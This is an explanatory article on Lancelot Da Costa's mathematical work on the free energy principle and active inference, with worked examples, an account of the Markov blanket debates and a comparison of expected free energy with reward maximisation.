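# Lancelot Da Costa on active inference as a formal theory of agency

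## Who is Lancelot Da Costa, and what is active inference?

Lancelot Da Costa is a mathematician who works on the free energy principle and active inference. The principle, proposed by the British neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a theory of how living things and other self-maintaining systems behave. It holds that anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings behaves as if it minimised a single quantity, variational free energy, which measures how badly a model of the world fits incoming observations. Active inference is a framework built on this principle for modelling particular agents. Each agent has a probabilistic model of its world, and perceiving, learning and acting all serve inference under that model. Da Costa has contributed mainly to the underlying mathematics, nearly always with co-authors, often including Friston.

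### From pure mathematics to brain theory

According to the notes to his interview on the podcast MLST, Da Costa studied mathematics for his first degree at EPFL (the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne) and the University of Toronto. He then earned a master's in pure mathematics at Cambridge, followed by another in brain sciences at University College London (UCL).

In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), Da Costa recalls hearing of the free energy principle from a friend while he was finishing at Cambridge. He did not understand it, but he was excited by the prospect of accounting for the whole brain through the minimisation of one objective. At UCL he worked with Friston on models of neural dynamics and came to see the principle as "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations. Friston had spent a decade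 trying to supply them and, by Da Costa's account, had made considerable progress. Da Costa saw the remaining work as an opportunity for a mathematician.

He arranged a doctorate at Imperial College London under Friston and Grigorios Pavliotis, an expert on stochastic differential equations, which describe motion that is partly deterministic and partly random. The thesis, dated October 2023, collects three papers. One concerns entropy production, a measure of how far a process differs from the same process run backwards. Another shows when the inside of a system can be said to infer the outside, and the third gives a mathematical statement of the principle itself. Da Costa left out nearly all his work on artificial intelligence, although he wanted an "unbroken narrative" from physics through neuroscience to AI. In the MLST interview, he and the host, Tim Scarfe, contrasted active inference,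 as an attempt to mimic human intelligence, with approaches that aim for the greatest capability. This contrast is less prominent in the papers.

After his doctorate, Da Costa joined VERSES, a Vancouver company developing AI based on these ideas, with Friston as its chief science officer. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, November 2025) lists him at the VERSES research lab and at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research institute. In June 2026, VERSES announced that it was short of capital and would end its AI research, and that Friston had resigned (VERSES AI, 2026). The VERSES affiliation listed in the paper predates that decision.

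### Generative models and free energy

An agent in this theory has no direct access to the world. It receives observations and has to infer the hidden states that produced them. To do this, it uses a generative model (or world model), which is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations.

For example, suppose an agent is in a cold room with a heater it cannot see. The hidden state is "on" or "off", and the observation is "warm" or "cool". In the agent's model, the two states are equally likely before any observation. The probability of observing "cool" is 0.1 if the heater is on and 0.8 if it is off.

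The agent now gets a reading of cool. Multiplying each state's prior probability by the probability of that reading in that state gives 0.05 for on and 0.40 for off. Their sum, 0.45, is the model evidence, which is the probability the model assigned to this reading. Bayes' rule divides each product by that sum, so the agent should now believe with probability 0.89 that the heater is off. The surprise of the reading is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80 nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution, and "surprise" does not imply any feeling.

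With two states the sum is trivial. With twenty interacting hidden variables of ten values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations to add up, and exact inference is usually out of the question. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. The agent starts from a guess Q(s) about the hidden states and adjusts it so as to lower the variational free energy:

F[Q] = E_Q[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

Here E_Q is the average under the guess, and P(o, s) is the generative model's probability for observation o together with state s. The agent has both ingredients, its own guess and its own model. To see what F measures, split P(o, s) into P(s|o) × P(o). The formula then becomes

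F[Q] = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the guess and the exact answer. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of Q(s)/P(s|o). Swapping the two distributions changes its value, so it is not a true distance. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise. F is therefore never less than the surprise, and the difference between them is exactly the error in the guess.

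The same quantity also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the KL divergence of the guess from the prior, which measures how far the agent has moved its beliefs. Accuracy is the average log probability of the reading under the guess. For the cool reading, three possible guesses give the following values, in nats.

| Belief that the heater is off | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
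|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no update) | 0 | −1.26 | 1.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.89 (exact answer) | 0.34 | −0.45 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The overconfident guess fits the reading best, but it scores worse than the exact answer because it is further from the prior than one reading justifies.

No choice of Q brings free energy below the surprise, 0.80. Better inference lowers free energy to that value but doesn't change the surprise. To reduce surprise, the agent has to change its model or what it observes, so a theory built on free energy needs learning and action as well as perception.

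### The agent, step by step

*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out a complete agent of this kind. Friston and others had published the algorithm earlier, but by 2020 it had many variants, and the paper derives it from start to finish in one place. Da Costa and his colleagues separate the principle, which they take to follow from assumptions about systems that persist, from the algorithm, which is a hypothesis about how a brain might carry out the principle. An experiment could therefore count against the algorithm without counting against the principle.

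The agent's world model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step, the world is in one of finitely many states, and the agent sees an observation instead of the state. The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Three sets of numbers define the model: the probabilities of the initial state (D), the probabilities of moving between states under each action (B), and the probabilities of each observation in each state (A). In the heater example, D is the even prior, and A contains the probabilities 0.1 and 0.8 and their complements. The example does not use B yet because the agent has not acted.

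**Inferring states.** The agent forms beliefs about past, present and future states under each policy, meaning each sequence of actions it might follow. It adjusts these beliefs in steps that reduce free energy, keeping a running total of the steps and passing it through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent treats its beliefs about different time steps as independent of one another once the policy is fixed. This makes the beliefs somewhat less accurate, since successive states in a POMDP do depend on each other. The authors chose this simplification partly for teaching, and the software of the time already used a better approximation.

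In *Neural dynamics under active inference* (2020), Da Costa, Parr and colleagues argued that this updating is biologically plausible because it matches standard models in which a neural population's firing rate is a sigmoid function of its membrane potential. Their second reason was that it approximates natural gradient descent, which reaches the minimum by short paths that therefore use little metabolic energy. They supported the efficiency claim with a derivation and simulations of two tasks, and acknowledged that the simulated brain signals still needed testing against real ones.

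**Scoring policies.** So far, the agent in the cold room has no reason to act. Suppose it can either wait, which leaves the heater as it is, or press a switch that leaves the heater on nine times out of ten, whatever its earlier state. If it waits, it expects another cool reading with probability 0.72 and will mostly be right, so an agent that cared only about predicting well could stay in the cold indefinitely.

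Active inference motivates an agent by representing its preferences as probabilities. The preference model assigns high probability to the states or observations the agent favours, say 0.9 to "on" and 0.1 to "off". Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, in which the agent expects to end up where it would like to be and acts to make that expectation come true. Each policy has an expected free energy, G, the sum of risk (the KL divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes) and ambiguity (how uncertain observations will be given the states). Lower values are better, so pressing the switch, at 0.34, is better than waiting, at 2.19.

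Applying the softmax to −G gives pressing a probability of 0.86. Multiplying G by an extra parameter, usually written γ, before this step can make the choice more decisive. With γ = 4, the probability of pressing rises above 0.999. This parameter has been linked to dopamine, as a signal of confidence in the chosen policy.

Unlike a reward, a preference of this form is a target to match, in this case a probability of 0.9. A perfect switch that always left the heater on would score 0.43, worse than the unreliable switch's 0.34. A modeller who wants an agent that always seeks warmth has to set the preference very close to 1.

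Some preferences also have to stay unchanged by learning. An agent that revised them from experience could spend a long time in the cold, come to expect cold, and so come to prefer it. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by treating basic preferences, such as a body temperature near 37 °C, as innate and fixed with infinite precision. A modeller can give an agent any preferences, but Da Costa and colleagues hold that an animal inherits its own.

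**Acting.** The agent adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action and picks the action with the largest total. If one policy with probability 0.4 begins with waiting, and two others with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25 begin with pressing, the agent presses, even though the most probable single policy begins with waiting.

In the heater example, the agent presses either way. Before the next reading, it believes with probability 0.9 that the heater is on. If it then feels warm, the probability rises to 0.98, and the surprise of the new reading is 0.19 nats, compared with 0.80 nats for the first.

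This procedure becomes difficult for longer plans because the agent has to score every policy, and four actions over ten steps already make more than a million. Da Costa and his co-authors suggest that the agent drop any policy whose score falls far behind the best, much as people abandon a line of thought when they encounter a large loss. They acknowledge that this pruning cannot handle very large policy spaces, for which they prefer a hierarchy of models. One step at a slow upper level covers a whole sequence at a faster lower level, so several shallow searches replace a deep one.

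**Updating parameters.** The agent learns more slowly, at the end of a trial of several steps. It stores its knowledge of A as counts of how often each observation has gone with each state. Since it never sees the states, it divides each new observation among them in proportion to its beliefs. Suppose it starts with counts of 8 cool and 2 warm readings for "off", and 1 cool and 9 warm for "on". The first cool reading adds 0.89 to the cool count for "off" and 0.11 to the cool count for "on". This raises its estimated chance of a cool reading with the heater off from 0.80 to 0.816. The authors note that this rule has the same form as Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together.

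Counts only grow, so the agent becomes more certain and each new reading changes its beliefs less. This works well in a stable world, but if someone replaced the heater with a different one, an agent with ten thousand counts would take a very long time to adjust.

One response is structure learning, which lets the agent change the model's structure as well as its numbers. Da Costa and colleagues describe a way to test whether a simpler model would suffice. It takes little computation because the agent doesn't have to fit that model from scratch. The agent divides the simpler model's prior by its current prior and averages this ratio under its current beliefs. The average is the factor by which the simpler model explains the data better or worse. If the heater is always off in the simpler model, the ratio is 2 for "off" and 0 for "on". After one cool reading, the average is 1.78, which favours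 the simpler model. After one warm reading instead, it is 0.36, so the agent should keep both states.

Growing a model is harder. The agent can keep spare hidden states and start using one when nothing it knows explains an observation, such as its first sight of a cat after seeing only birds. The authors said in 2020 that nobody had a complete set of mechanisms for this. They also called finding the right generative model the key challenge for the whole approach, because all of the agent's behaviour depends on it. Five years later, Da Costa and colleagues still named learning structure and parameters together, at scale, as the core unsolved problem. In the studies of robots and human behaviour they reviewed, researchers had written the structure by hand, although methods that grow a model step by step had by then learned to play simple video games.

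## When can a physical system be said to infer its surroundings?

In the models described so far, a researcher gives the agent its world model. A theory of living things has to explain where the model comes from, because nobody gives one to a cell. Bayesian mechanics is an attempt to explain this through physics. It describes the motion of a system's internal states as updating beliefs about the states outside. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, set out conditions under which this description is mathematically correct. The paper became the third chapter of Da Costa's thesis.

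### Blankets and the synchronisation map

Da Costa and his co-authors divide the world into external states (η), internal states (μ) and the blanket states between them (b). In a cell, the blanket could be the membrane. It is a Markov blanket if the internal and external states are independent of each other given b:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

Someone who already knew the state of the membrane would then learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. Without that knowledge, the inside may still be informative about the outside, because the two can be correlated through the membrane.

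Each blanket state b has a corresponding average external state, η(b), and average internal state, μ(b). A synchronisation map is a function σ that maps the average internal state to the average external state, so that σ(μ(b)) = η(b) for every blanket state b.

For example, a receptor in the membrane of an imaginary cell has activity b, and every quantity is measured as a deviation from its usual value. The average nutrient level outside is 2b, and the average level of a signalling molecule inside is 0.5b. The synchronisation map multiplies by 4, so when b is 3, it takes the average signal of 1.5 to the average nutrient level of 6.

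Such a map doesn't always exist. It exists if and only if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. Suppose the cell has two receptors, and the average signal equals the activity of the first while the average nutrient level equals the activity of the second. Receptor activities of (1, 0) and (1, 5) both give an average signal of 1, but the average nutrient levels are 0 and 5, so no function can map the average signal to the average nutrient level. The Markov blanket can be perfect in this case, so a blanket alone is not enough for inference.

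Da Costa and colleagues show that the map exists with probability one if the couplings are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. With fewer internal variables, some changes in the blanket do not change the average internal state, so the map usually does not exist.

To turn matching averages into beliefs, they assign each internal state a probability distribution over external states. It is centred on σ(μ) and has the same spread as the true distribution of external states given the blanket. Suppose the receptor's activity has variance 1, and the nutrient and the signal each vary around their averages with variance 1. At b = 3, a signal of 1.5 encodes exactly the right belief. A signal of 2 encodes a belief centred on 8 instead of 6, which has a KL divergence of 2 nats from the right one. Its free energy is 2.125 nats higher than that of a signal of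 1.5, and the extra 0.125 arises because a signal of 2 is less probable.

The average internal state therefore minimises variational free energy, but an actual internal state may be a poor guide to the surroundings. In this cell, estimating the nutrient level as four times the signal gives a mean squared error of 17, while ignoring the signal and always guessing the usual level gives only 5. If the signal varied around its average with a variance of 0.01, the error from using it would fall to 1.16. The theorem holds in both cases, but the signal would be a good guide to nutrient levels only in the second.

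The surroundings also "infer" the cell in the same sense, because dividing the average nutrient level by 4 gives the average signal. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) accept this symmetry in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* and describe it as inside and outside tracking each other.

### From averages to motion

The 2021 paper then adds dynamics by considering systems at a steady state, where individual states keep changing but the overall probability distribution stays the same. This distribution serves as the generative model because it specifies how external states relate to blanket and internal ones. It summarizes how the cell and its surroundings usually behave, and the cell doesn't have to store it.

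Motion at a steady state has two parts. One pulls the system towards more probable states, while random fluctuations push it away. The other, called solenoidal flow, circulates among states of equal probability. In simulations that began with an improbable blanket state, Da Costa and colleagues found that average free energy fell as the system returned to its usual range, though circulation could make it rise temporarily. They note that the overall fall simply reflects the low free energy of probable states.

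Da Costa and colleagues also split the blanket into sensory states, such as receptors, and active states, such as muscles. On average, the active states counteract disturbances in the sensory states, much as a standard industrial controller brings a machine back to its set point. They interpret the steady state as the system's preferences. On that reading, though, a system prefers whatever it usually does, even if an observer would call it harmful.

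In the thesis paper on entropy production, Da Costa and Pavliotis show how to measure the irreversibility that this circulation causes, even when random noise doesn't reach every variable. The circulation determines whether a physical separation produces a Markov blanket, but measuring the irreversibility doesn't establish that anything performs inference.

### Does separation produce a blanket?

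The inside and outside of a membrane seem to affect each other only through the membrane. Early accounts of the free energy principle treated this lack of direct influence as equivalent to conditional independence. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither implies the other.

A system can have a Markov blanket even when its internal and external states influence each other directly. Da Costa and colleagues give an example of a three-variable process with an exact Markov blanket, in which the internal state pushes the external state down and the external state pushes the internal state up, each with a strength of 2. The solenoidal flow produces this exchange while keeping the two states conditionally independent given the blanket.

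There can also be separation without a blanket. Suppose the receptor in the imaginary cell fluctuates on its own and pushes both the nutrient and the signal with strength 1. All three variables drift back to zero at rate 1 and receive independent random kicks of equal size. The signal inside and the nutrient outside don't affect each other directly, but given the receptor's present activity, they still have a correlation of 0.2, because both carry traces of its earlier activity. With a pushing strength of 0.1, the correlation is only 0.0025.

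Traces of this kind raise the question of how a system with an exact blanket could have any memory. In *Memory and Markov Blankets* (2021), Parr, Da Costa and their co-authors answered that independence at steady state is compatible with memory, because the influence of a system's earlier configuration takes time to fade.

Biehl and colleagues raised a further problem with one way to guarantee a blanket, which is to remove the solenoidal flow between the different groups of states. The groups then interact in a chain, and sensory states can no longer affect internal states directly, so it is doubtful whether they should be called "sensory". They also gave a counterexample to the central lemma of Friston's 2013 paper, which said that a system with a blanket moves down the gradient of a free energy defined by beliefs that depend only on its internal states. The critique does not affect models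 in which a researcher assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy, such as the model of the agent with the heater.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the observations were correct but none refuted the principle. They conceded that separation and conditional independence are different conditions, and said that the principle applies only where both hold, which early papers had not made explicit. They also proposed a less restrictive form in which solenoidal flow may link external with sensory states, and internal with active ones. This lets sensory states influence internal states directly, which deals with the problem of the chain. The reply defends the mathematics well, but it leaves a narrower principle and raises the question of how many systems meet both conditions.

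In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied this for weakly coupled linear systems. They found that separation gives a blanket as a first approximation, but that an exact blanket requires special arrangements, such as symmetric couplings or terms that happen to cancel. Removing the solenoidal flow between groups is harder still, because it requires the groups to influence each other symmetrically, and living things and their environments typically affect each other unequally. They expected similar difficulties with the less restrictive form and with nonlinear systems.

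They did find that synchronisation maps are common, but the maps don't depend on a blanket. In the cell with the shared receptor, for example, the average nutrient level and the average signal given receptor activity s are both s/2, so a map exists even though the blanket condition fails.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that separation does not always produce a Markov blanket. For systems with a Gaussian steady state, they derived the exact condition for a blanket to exist. In its less restrictive form, the condition holds when no sensory variable is linked to both an external and an internal variable, to one by solenoidal flow and to the other by statistical dependence, or when such links cancel out. They argued that these shared links become unlikely in large systems where each variable has few links.

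A calculation supports this for a single pair. Suppose an external and an internal variable are each linked to three sensory variables chosen at random. The chance that they share none is 0.29 with ten sensory variables, 0.91 with a hundred and 0.99 with a thousand. But a blanket requires that no pair share one. With a hundred variables on each side and a thousand sensory variables, about 90 of the 10,000 pairs would still share a sensory variable.

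Chance alone is therefore not enough, so the argument has to rely on geometry. If only neighbours interact, variables deep inside a body may be too far from those outside to share any links with them. Heins and Da Costa considered this plausible for cells, neurons and groups of animals, but left testing it in realistic models to future work.

### Blankets over paths

In the cell with the shared receptor, inside and outside are correlated because of the receptor's past. The correlation disappears once the receptor's entire history and the starting state are known. The 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues uses this idea to define a Markov blanket over paths instead of states.

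In this scheme, external states do not directly influence active or internal states, and internal states do not directly influence sensory or external states. Sensory states may still influence internal states, and active states may influence external states. If the random fluctuations are also independent, the internal and external paths are independent given the starting state and the path of the blanket, which consists of the sensory and active states. This follows from the pattern of influences alone and does not require a steady state or any restriction on solenoidal flow.

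Da Costa writes in his thesis that a blanket over paths has turned out to be "the proper way to define a boundary". The 2021 results, however, use blankets over states. The sparse coupling conjecture, which would connect the two, is that a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in random systems that are sufficiently large and nonlinear. The three-variable cell is too small and simple to be a counterexample.

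The first evidence came from simulations of a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021), by Friston, Da Costa and others, added a pair of sparsely coupled chaotic systems, showing that the approach can extend beyond linear motion. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), by Maxwell Ramstead, Da Costa and others, reports a proof that blankets occur with probability one in many coupled systems of sufficient size. The proof does not cover all of them, and in October 2023 Da Costa still described the demonstrations as partial.

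Paths also matter for what may be Aguilera and colleagues' most serious objection. The free energy argument describes a state's average velocity over all the occasions when the blanket has a given value. Some papers treated this as the velocity of the average state, which is a different quantity and can have the opposite sign. For example, when the shared receptor's activity is 2, the average nutrient level is 1 and the nutrient is rising at an average rate of 1. But the receptor's activity is expected to fall at a rate of 2, so the average nutrient level that goes with it is falling at a rate of 1.

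Later papers claimed only that inference appears on average, but Aguilera and colleagues objected that this does little to predict what any individual system will do. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, a comment on their critique, Sakthivadivel (2022) found their derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectured that a version based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory power.

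The 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues offers such a version for the path of least action, which is the most probable path and the one a system follows if its random fluctuations are zero. Along this path, internal and active states move according to the gradient of free energy. This avoids confusing the two velocities, although a noisy system may stray far from its most probable path. The argument also requires internal states and active states to each outnumber sensory states, so it excludes very simple things.

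The word "inference" raises a further difficulty. Variational inference normally reduces the error in a guess, but Friston and colleagues define the system's belief as the exact answer from the outset, so there is never an error to reduce. They ask whether calling this inference is "just teleological window-dressing", and answer that the equations have the same form as those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track hidden quantities from a stream of data.

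The derivation uses generalised coordinates, which list a variable's position, velocity, acceleration and so on, so that a single point represents a short stretch of path. These coordinates allow for smooth fluctuations, which are more realistic for most biological systems than the white noise assumed elsewhere. Da Costa considers the reliance on white noise perhaps the main limitation of his thesis. In nonlinear systems, however, the approximation using generalised coordinates is accurate only over short periods.

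### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

All of these results begin with a choice of which variables count as inside, outside and blanket, and critics have argued that this choice largely determines the conclusions. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), a computational study of chemical spots that copy themselves, summarises two versions of this criticism. The first, from 2021, is that anyone can impose a blanket on a system after the fact and then redescribe its behaviour as inference, which makes the theory hard to falsify. The second, from 2022, is that the literature confuses two kinds of blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a feature of probability distributions, whereas Friston's blankets also restrict which states can physically influence which.

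*On Bayesian Mechanics* largely accepts that the starting point is a definition. It presents the free energy principle as a method for studying "things", which it defines by stipulation in terms of blankets and sparse coupling. Beren Millidge co-wrote both this paper and the critique by Aguilera and colleagues. Friston and colleagues take a similar position in their 2022 paper, calling the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and comparing it to the principle of least action in physics. No one can learn how to throw a ball from the principle of least action, but it can be used to calculate a particular ball's path. Similarly, they argue, a specific generative model makes predictions that can fail, although the free energy principle itself, as mathematics, is not falsifiable.

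This is a reasonable answer to the charge of unfalsifiability, but if "thing" means "whatever has a blanket", the mathematics cannot show that cells or brains are things. A successful generative model would not show it either, since a researcher can build one without assuming that the organism has a blanket. Some sympathetic researchers now claim less for blankets. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, uses Markov blankets and active inference to redescribe systems that already qualify as agents on other grounds, and denies that having a blanket makes something alive or an agent.

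Measurements could still settle whether a given organism has a blanket, at least once researchers have decided which variables to record. In 2021, Da Costa and colleagues described a test in which researchers would record an organism's internal states, its surroundings and the interface between them, check for conditional independence, and then check whether a synchronisation map exists. Their evidence came from simulations, and they called accounting for real data an outstanding challenge.

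## Does expected free energy explain choice better than reward?

Economists usually explain choice by assuming that an agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from a numerical reward, starts from the same idea, but its researchers often add a bonus for curiosity because agents that seek only reward explore too little. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Da Costa, Zhao, Samuel Tenka and Noor Sajid asked whether exploration and reward-seeking could both follow from one principle. They started from assumptions about physics and derived expected free energy, the score that the agent with the heater used to choose between waiting and pressing.

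### From physics to choice

The derivation divides the world into external states (s), observations (o) and autonomous states (a), which the agent controls. In a person, the observations correspond to sense organs such as the eyes and skin, and the autonomous states to the muscles and nervous system. Each letter stands for a whole path through time. A decision is a choice of future path for the autonomous states, given the agent's history (h), and agency is the process of making and carrying out such decisions.

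The main assumption is that people are "precise agents", meaning that the path of the external states completely determines the agent's observations and actions. Da Costa and colleagues justify this on the grounds that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics, but classical mechanics alone does not guarantee it. For example, two different trains of thought that left no trace outside the body would be different autonomous paths with the same external path.

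The proof starts from the negative log probability of an action. The rules of probability turn this into an average over everything that might follow the action:

−ln P(a|h) = E[ln P(o|s, a, h) + ln P(s|a, h) − ln P(a|s, o, h) − ln P(s, o|h)]

For a precise agent, s determines both o and a, so the first and third terms are each the logarithm of 1, which is zero. The other two terms are the expected free energy:

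G(a) = E[ln P(s|a, h) − ln P(s, o|h)]

Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s, o|a, h) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o|h) as its preferences. As in the heater example, G splits into risk and ambiguity, but risk now compares predicted with preferred paths instead of single outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues compare the avoidance of ambiguity to the streetlight effect, in which someone who has lost their keys at night looks first under the lamp, where they can see whether the keys are there.

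### Does the derivation explain behaviour?

The precise-agent assumption also makes ambiguity always zero. If the external path determines the observations, no uncertainty about them remains once the path is given. G then equals risk, which equals the negative log probability of the action.

Suppose there are four possible external paths, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two occur when the agent takes action one, so it takes action one with probability 0.6. Given action one, the first two paths have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, each 1/0.6 times its original value, so the risk is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. For action two it is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. Converting these risks back into probabilities gives the original action probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4.

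The "preferences" in this example are just the probabilities of what will happen, averaged over what the agent will do. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would also minimise expected free energy in this sense. The result only redescribes the agent's behaviour unless someone specifies the preferences independently of the choices it is meant to explain, for instance by estimating them in one setting and using them to predict choices in another.

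Active inference and reward are universal in the same way, so universality gives no reason to prefer one account over the other. Da Costa and colleagues correctly argue that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. But an agent that receives a reward of ln P(a|h) for each action, and chooses by applying the softmax to its rewards, reproduces the same behaviour.

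In *Active Inference*, a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) hold that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is always its beliefs, preferences or model assumptions, never its decision rule. On that view, no behaviour could count against the rule. The agency paper's claim that all differences in behaviour are differences in world model also depends on keeping the KL divergence. *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence* (2021), which Da Costa co-wrote, replaces the KL divergence with a wider family of divergences and finds that the choice of divergence can also change behaviour.

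Modellers usually work with coarser descriptions, in which the external states do not determine everything. Suppose a model merges the second and third paths, and the agent's observations do not distinguish them. The risks become 0.21 and 0.53 nats, and the softmax now gives action one a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.60. The proof that agents must follow the formula does not apply to coarse models, so the formula becomes a hypothesis that data could contradict. Coarse models also allow ambiguity, as with the unreliable readings in the heater example, and let the modeller choose preferences separately from behaviour.

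### Expected utility and experimental design

Da Costa and colleagues also relate G to two older theories of choice. Extrinsic value is the expected log probability of observations under the preferences. If we treat log preference as utility, maximising extrinsic value is the same as maximising expected utility. Intrinsic value is the expected information gain, which is the average KL divergence from the agent's beliefs about external states before it sees the observations to its beliefs afterwards. In Bayesian experimental design, statisticians choose the experiment that maximises this quantity.

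The negative sum of the two values is a lower bound on G, and the gap can be large. If the agent in the four-path example always sees the same thing, both values are zero for either action, but G is 0.51 for one action and 0.92 for the other. Maximising the two values is therefore not always the same as minimising G.

Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, treated the older theories as special cases of active inference, which reduces to experimental design when preferences are removed and to expected utility when information gain is removed. *Active Inference with People* (2026) applies this combination to adaptive experiments by choosing the design with the highest sum of information gain and expected utility.

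Sajid and colleagues compared the three objectives in a simulated T-maze. Cheese lies in the left or right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which one. The mouse has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it. The log preferences are 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for missing it and 0 otherwise.

Over 50 trials, the active inference agent always went to the cue and then to the cheese. The information-seeker visited the cue but never collected the cheese. The utility-maximiser was equally likely to start by visiting the cue or staying put, and earned less than the active inference agent.

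This result depends on how the agent plans, so it doesn't show that utility alone gives an agent no reason to seek information. The simulated agents scored ten fixed sequences of moves. Before the agent sees the cue, "cue, then left" has an expected utility of zero, because the cheese may be on the right. A utility-maximiser that could plan to go wherever the cue pointed would expect a utility of 5.76, since the correct arm yields the cheese 98% of the time, and so would visit the cue without any bonus for information.

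### Is the agent averse to risk?

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* uses a different T-maze to argue that expected free energy also makes agents avoid risk, which its authors value for safety. One top arm pays $1,000 for each step the agent spends there, and the other costs $1,000. The bottom arm contains the cue. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves, and this time it can leave any arm. According to Da Costa and colleagues, an active inference agent goes to the cue first, whereas an agent that maximises reward plus information gain is indifferent between the cue and the top arms.

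As a check, the risk of each first move can be calculated from the paper's own payoffs, treated as log preferences of 1000 for the rewarding arm, −1000 for the punishing arm and 0 elsewhere. The paper prints the signs the other way round, which would make the loss the preferred outcome. The agent does not know where the reward is, so every first move leads to one of two equally likely states. The average log preference of those states is zero for staying, for the cue and for a top arm, where 1000 and −1000 cancel. All the first moves therefore carry equal risk.

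Ambiguity is zero for all three moves, because the agent's location and the reward's position together determine what it sees. Da Costa and colleagues call staying more ambiguous because the agent learns nothing about the reward in the middle, but that is a lack of information gain, not ambiguity as they define it.

The result changes if the modeller sets preferences directly over observations, with 0 for seeing the middle or either cue colour. The table gives each first move's score in nats relative to staying. Lower scores are better.

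| First move | Average log preference | Risk plus ambiguity | Information gain | Score with preferences over observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Top arm | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Informative moves now have an advantage of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the cue and the top arm still tie. Considering both moves together does not break the tie, because either route has an expected total of 1000 if the agent goes to the rewarding arm second.

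Caution has to come from preferences that weigh losses more heavily than gains. Da Costa and colleagues note that changing the loss from −1000 to −1001 would make a reward-maximiser choose the cue. The same change would break the tie for the active inference agent by making the top arm 0.5 nats worse. Economists get the same effect with a utility function that falls faster for losses than it rises for gains. Without this asymmetry, minimising the KL divergence can even favour gambling. A coin toss between states with log preferences of 1000 and −1000 scores 0.69 nats better than one certain neutral state, because the divergence includes an entropy term that favours a spread of outcomes.

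### When active inference maximises reward

Active inference can also be judged by how well it maximises reward. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) asked when an active inference agent is Bellman optimal, meaning that it chooses the action with the greatest expected total reward in every state and at every time. They assumed that the agent knows the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states.

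To compare the two approaches, they made the preference for a state proportional to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β sets how strongly the agent favours high rewards. At moderate β, the agent tries to match these preferences, which is why a perfect switch scored worse than an unreliable one in the heater example. As β grows without limit, the agent prefers only the states with the highest reward, so the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent picks the one that leaves the widest range of future states open.

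Even in this limit, the standard scheme is Bellman optimal only when planning one step ahead. As *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (Barp, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the scheme scores fixed sequences of actions and pools those that begin with the same action. It therefore counts futures in which the agent ignores what it learns along the way.

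For example, suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or enter one of two rooms, chosen at random with equal probability. It will see which room it is in, and each room requires a different second action to earn 1. Any fixed sequence that enters a room has the right second action half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5, and the standard agent takes the sure 0.6. An agent that plans to choose its second action after seeing the room has an expected reward of 1.

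*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a scheme that can make the second kind of plan. It scores an action by its immediate expected free energy plus the average score of the best actions in the states that might follow. Da Costa and colleagues proved that, in the same limit, this matches backward induction, the standard method of finding the best final action in every state and then working back to the present. The scheme is then Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps.

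When states are hidden, these results also require exact inference, which the published version of sophisticated inference generally does not perform. Experiments support the basic point about planning. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) found in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that policies that respond to the current state outperform fixed plans in a maze with random transitions.

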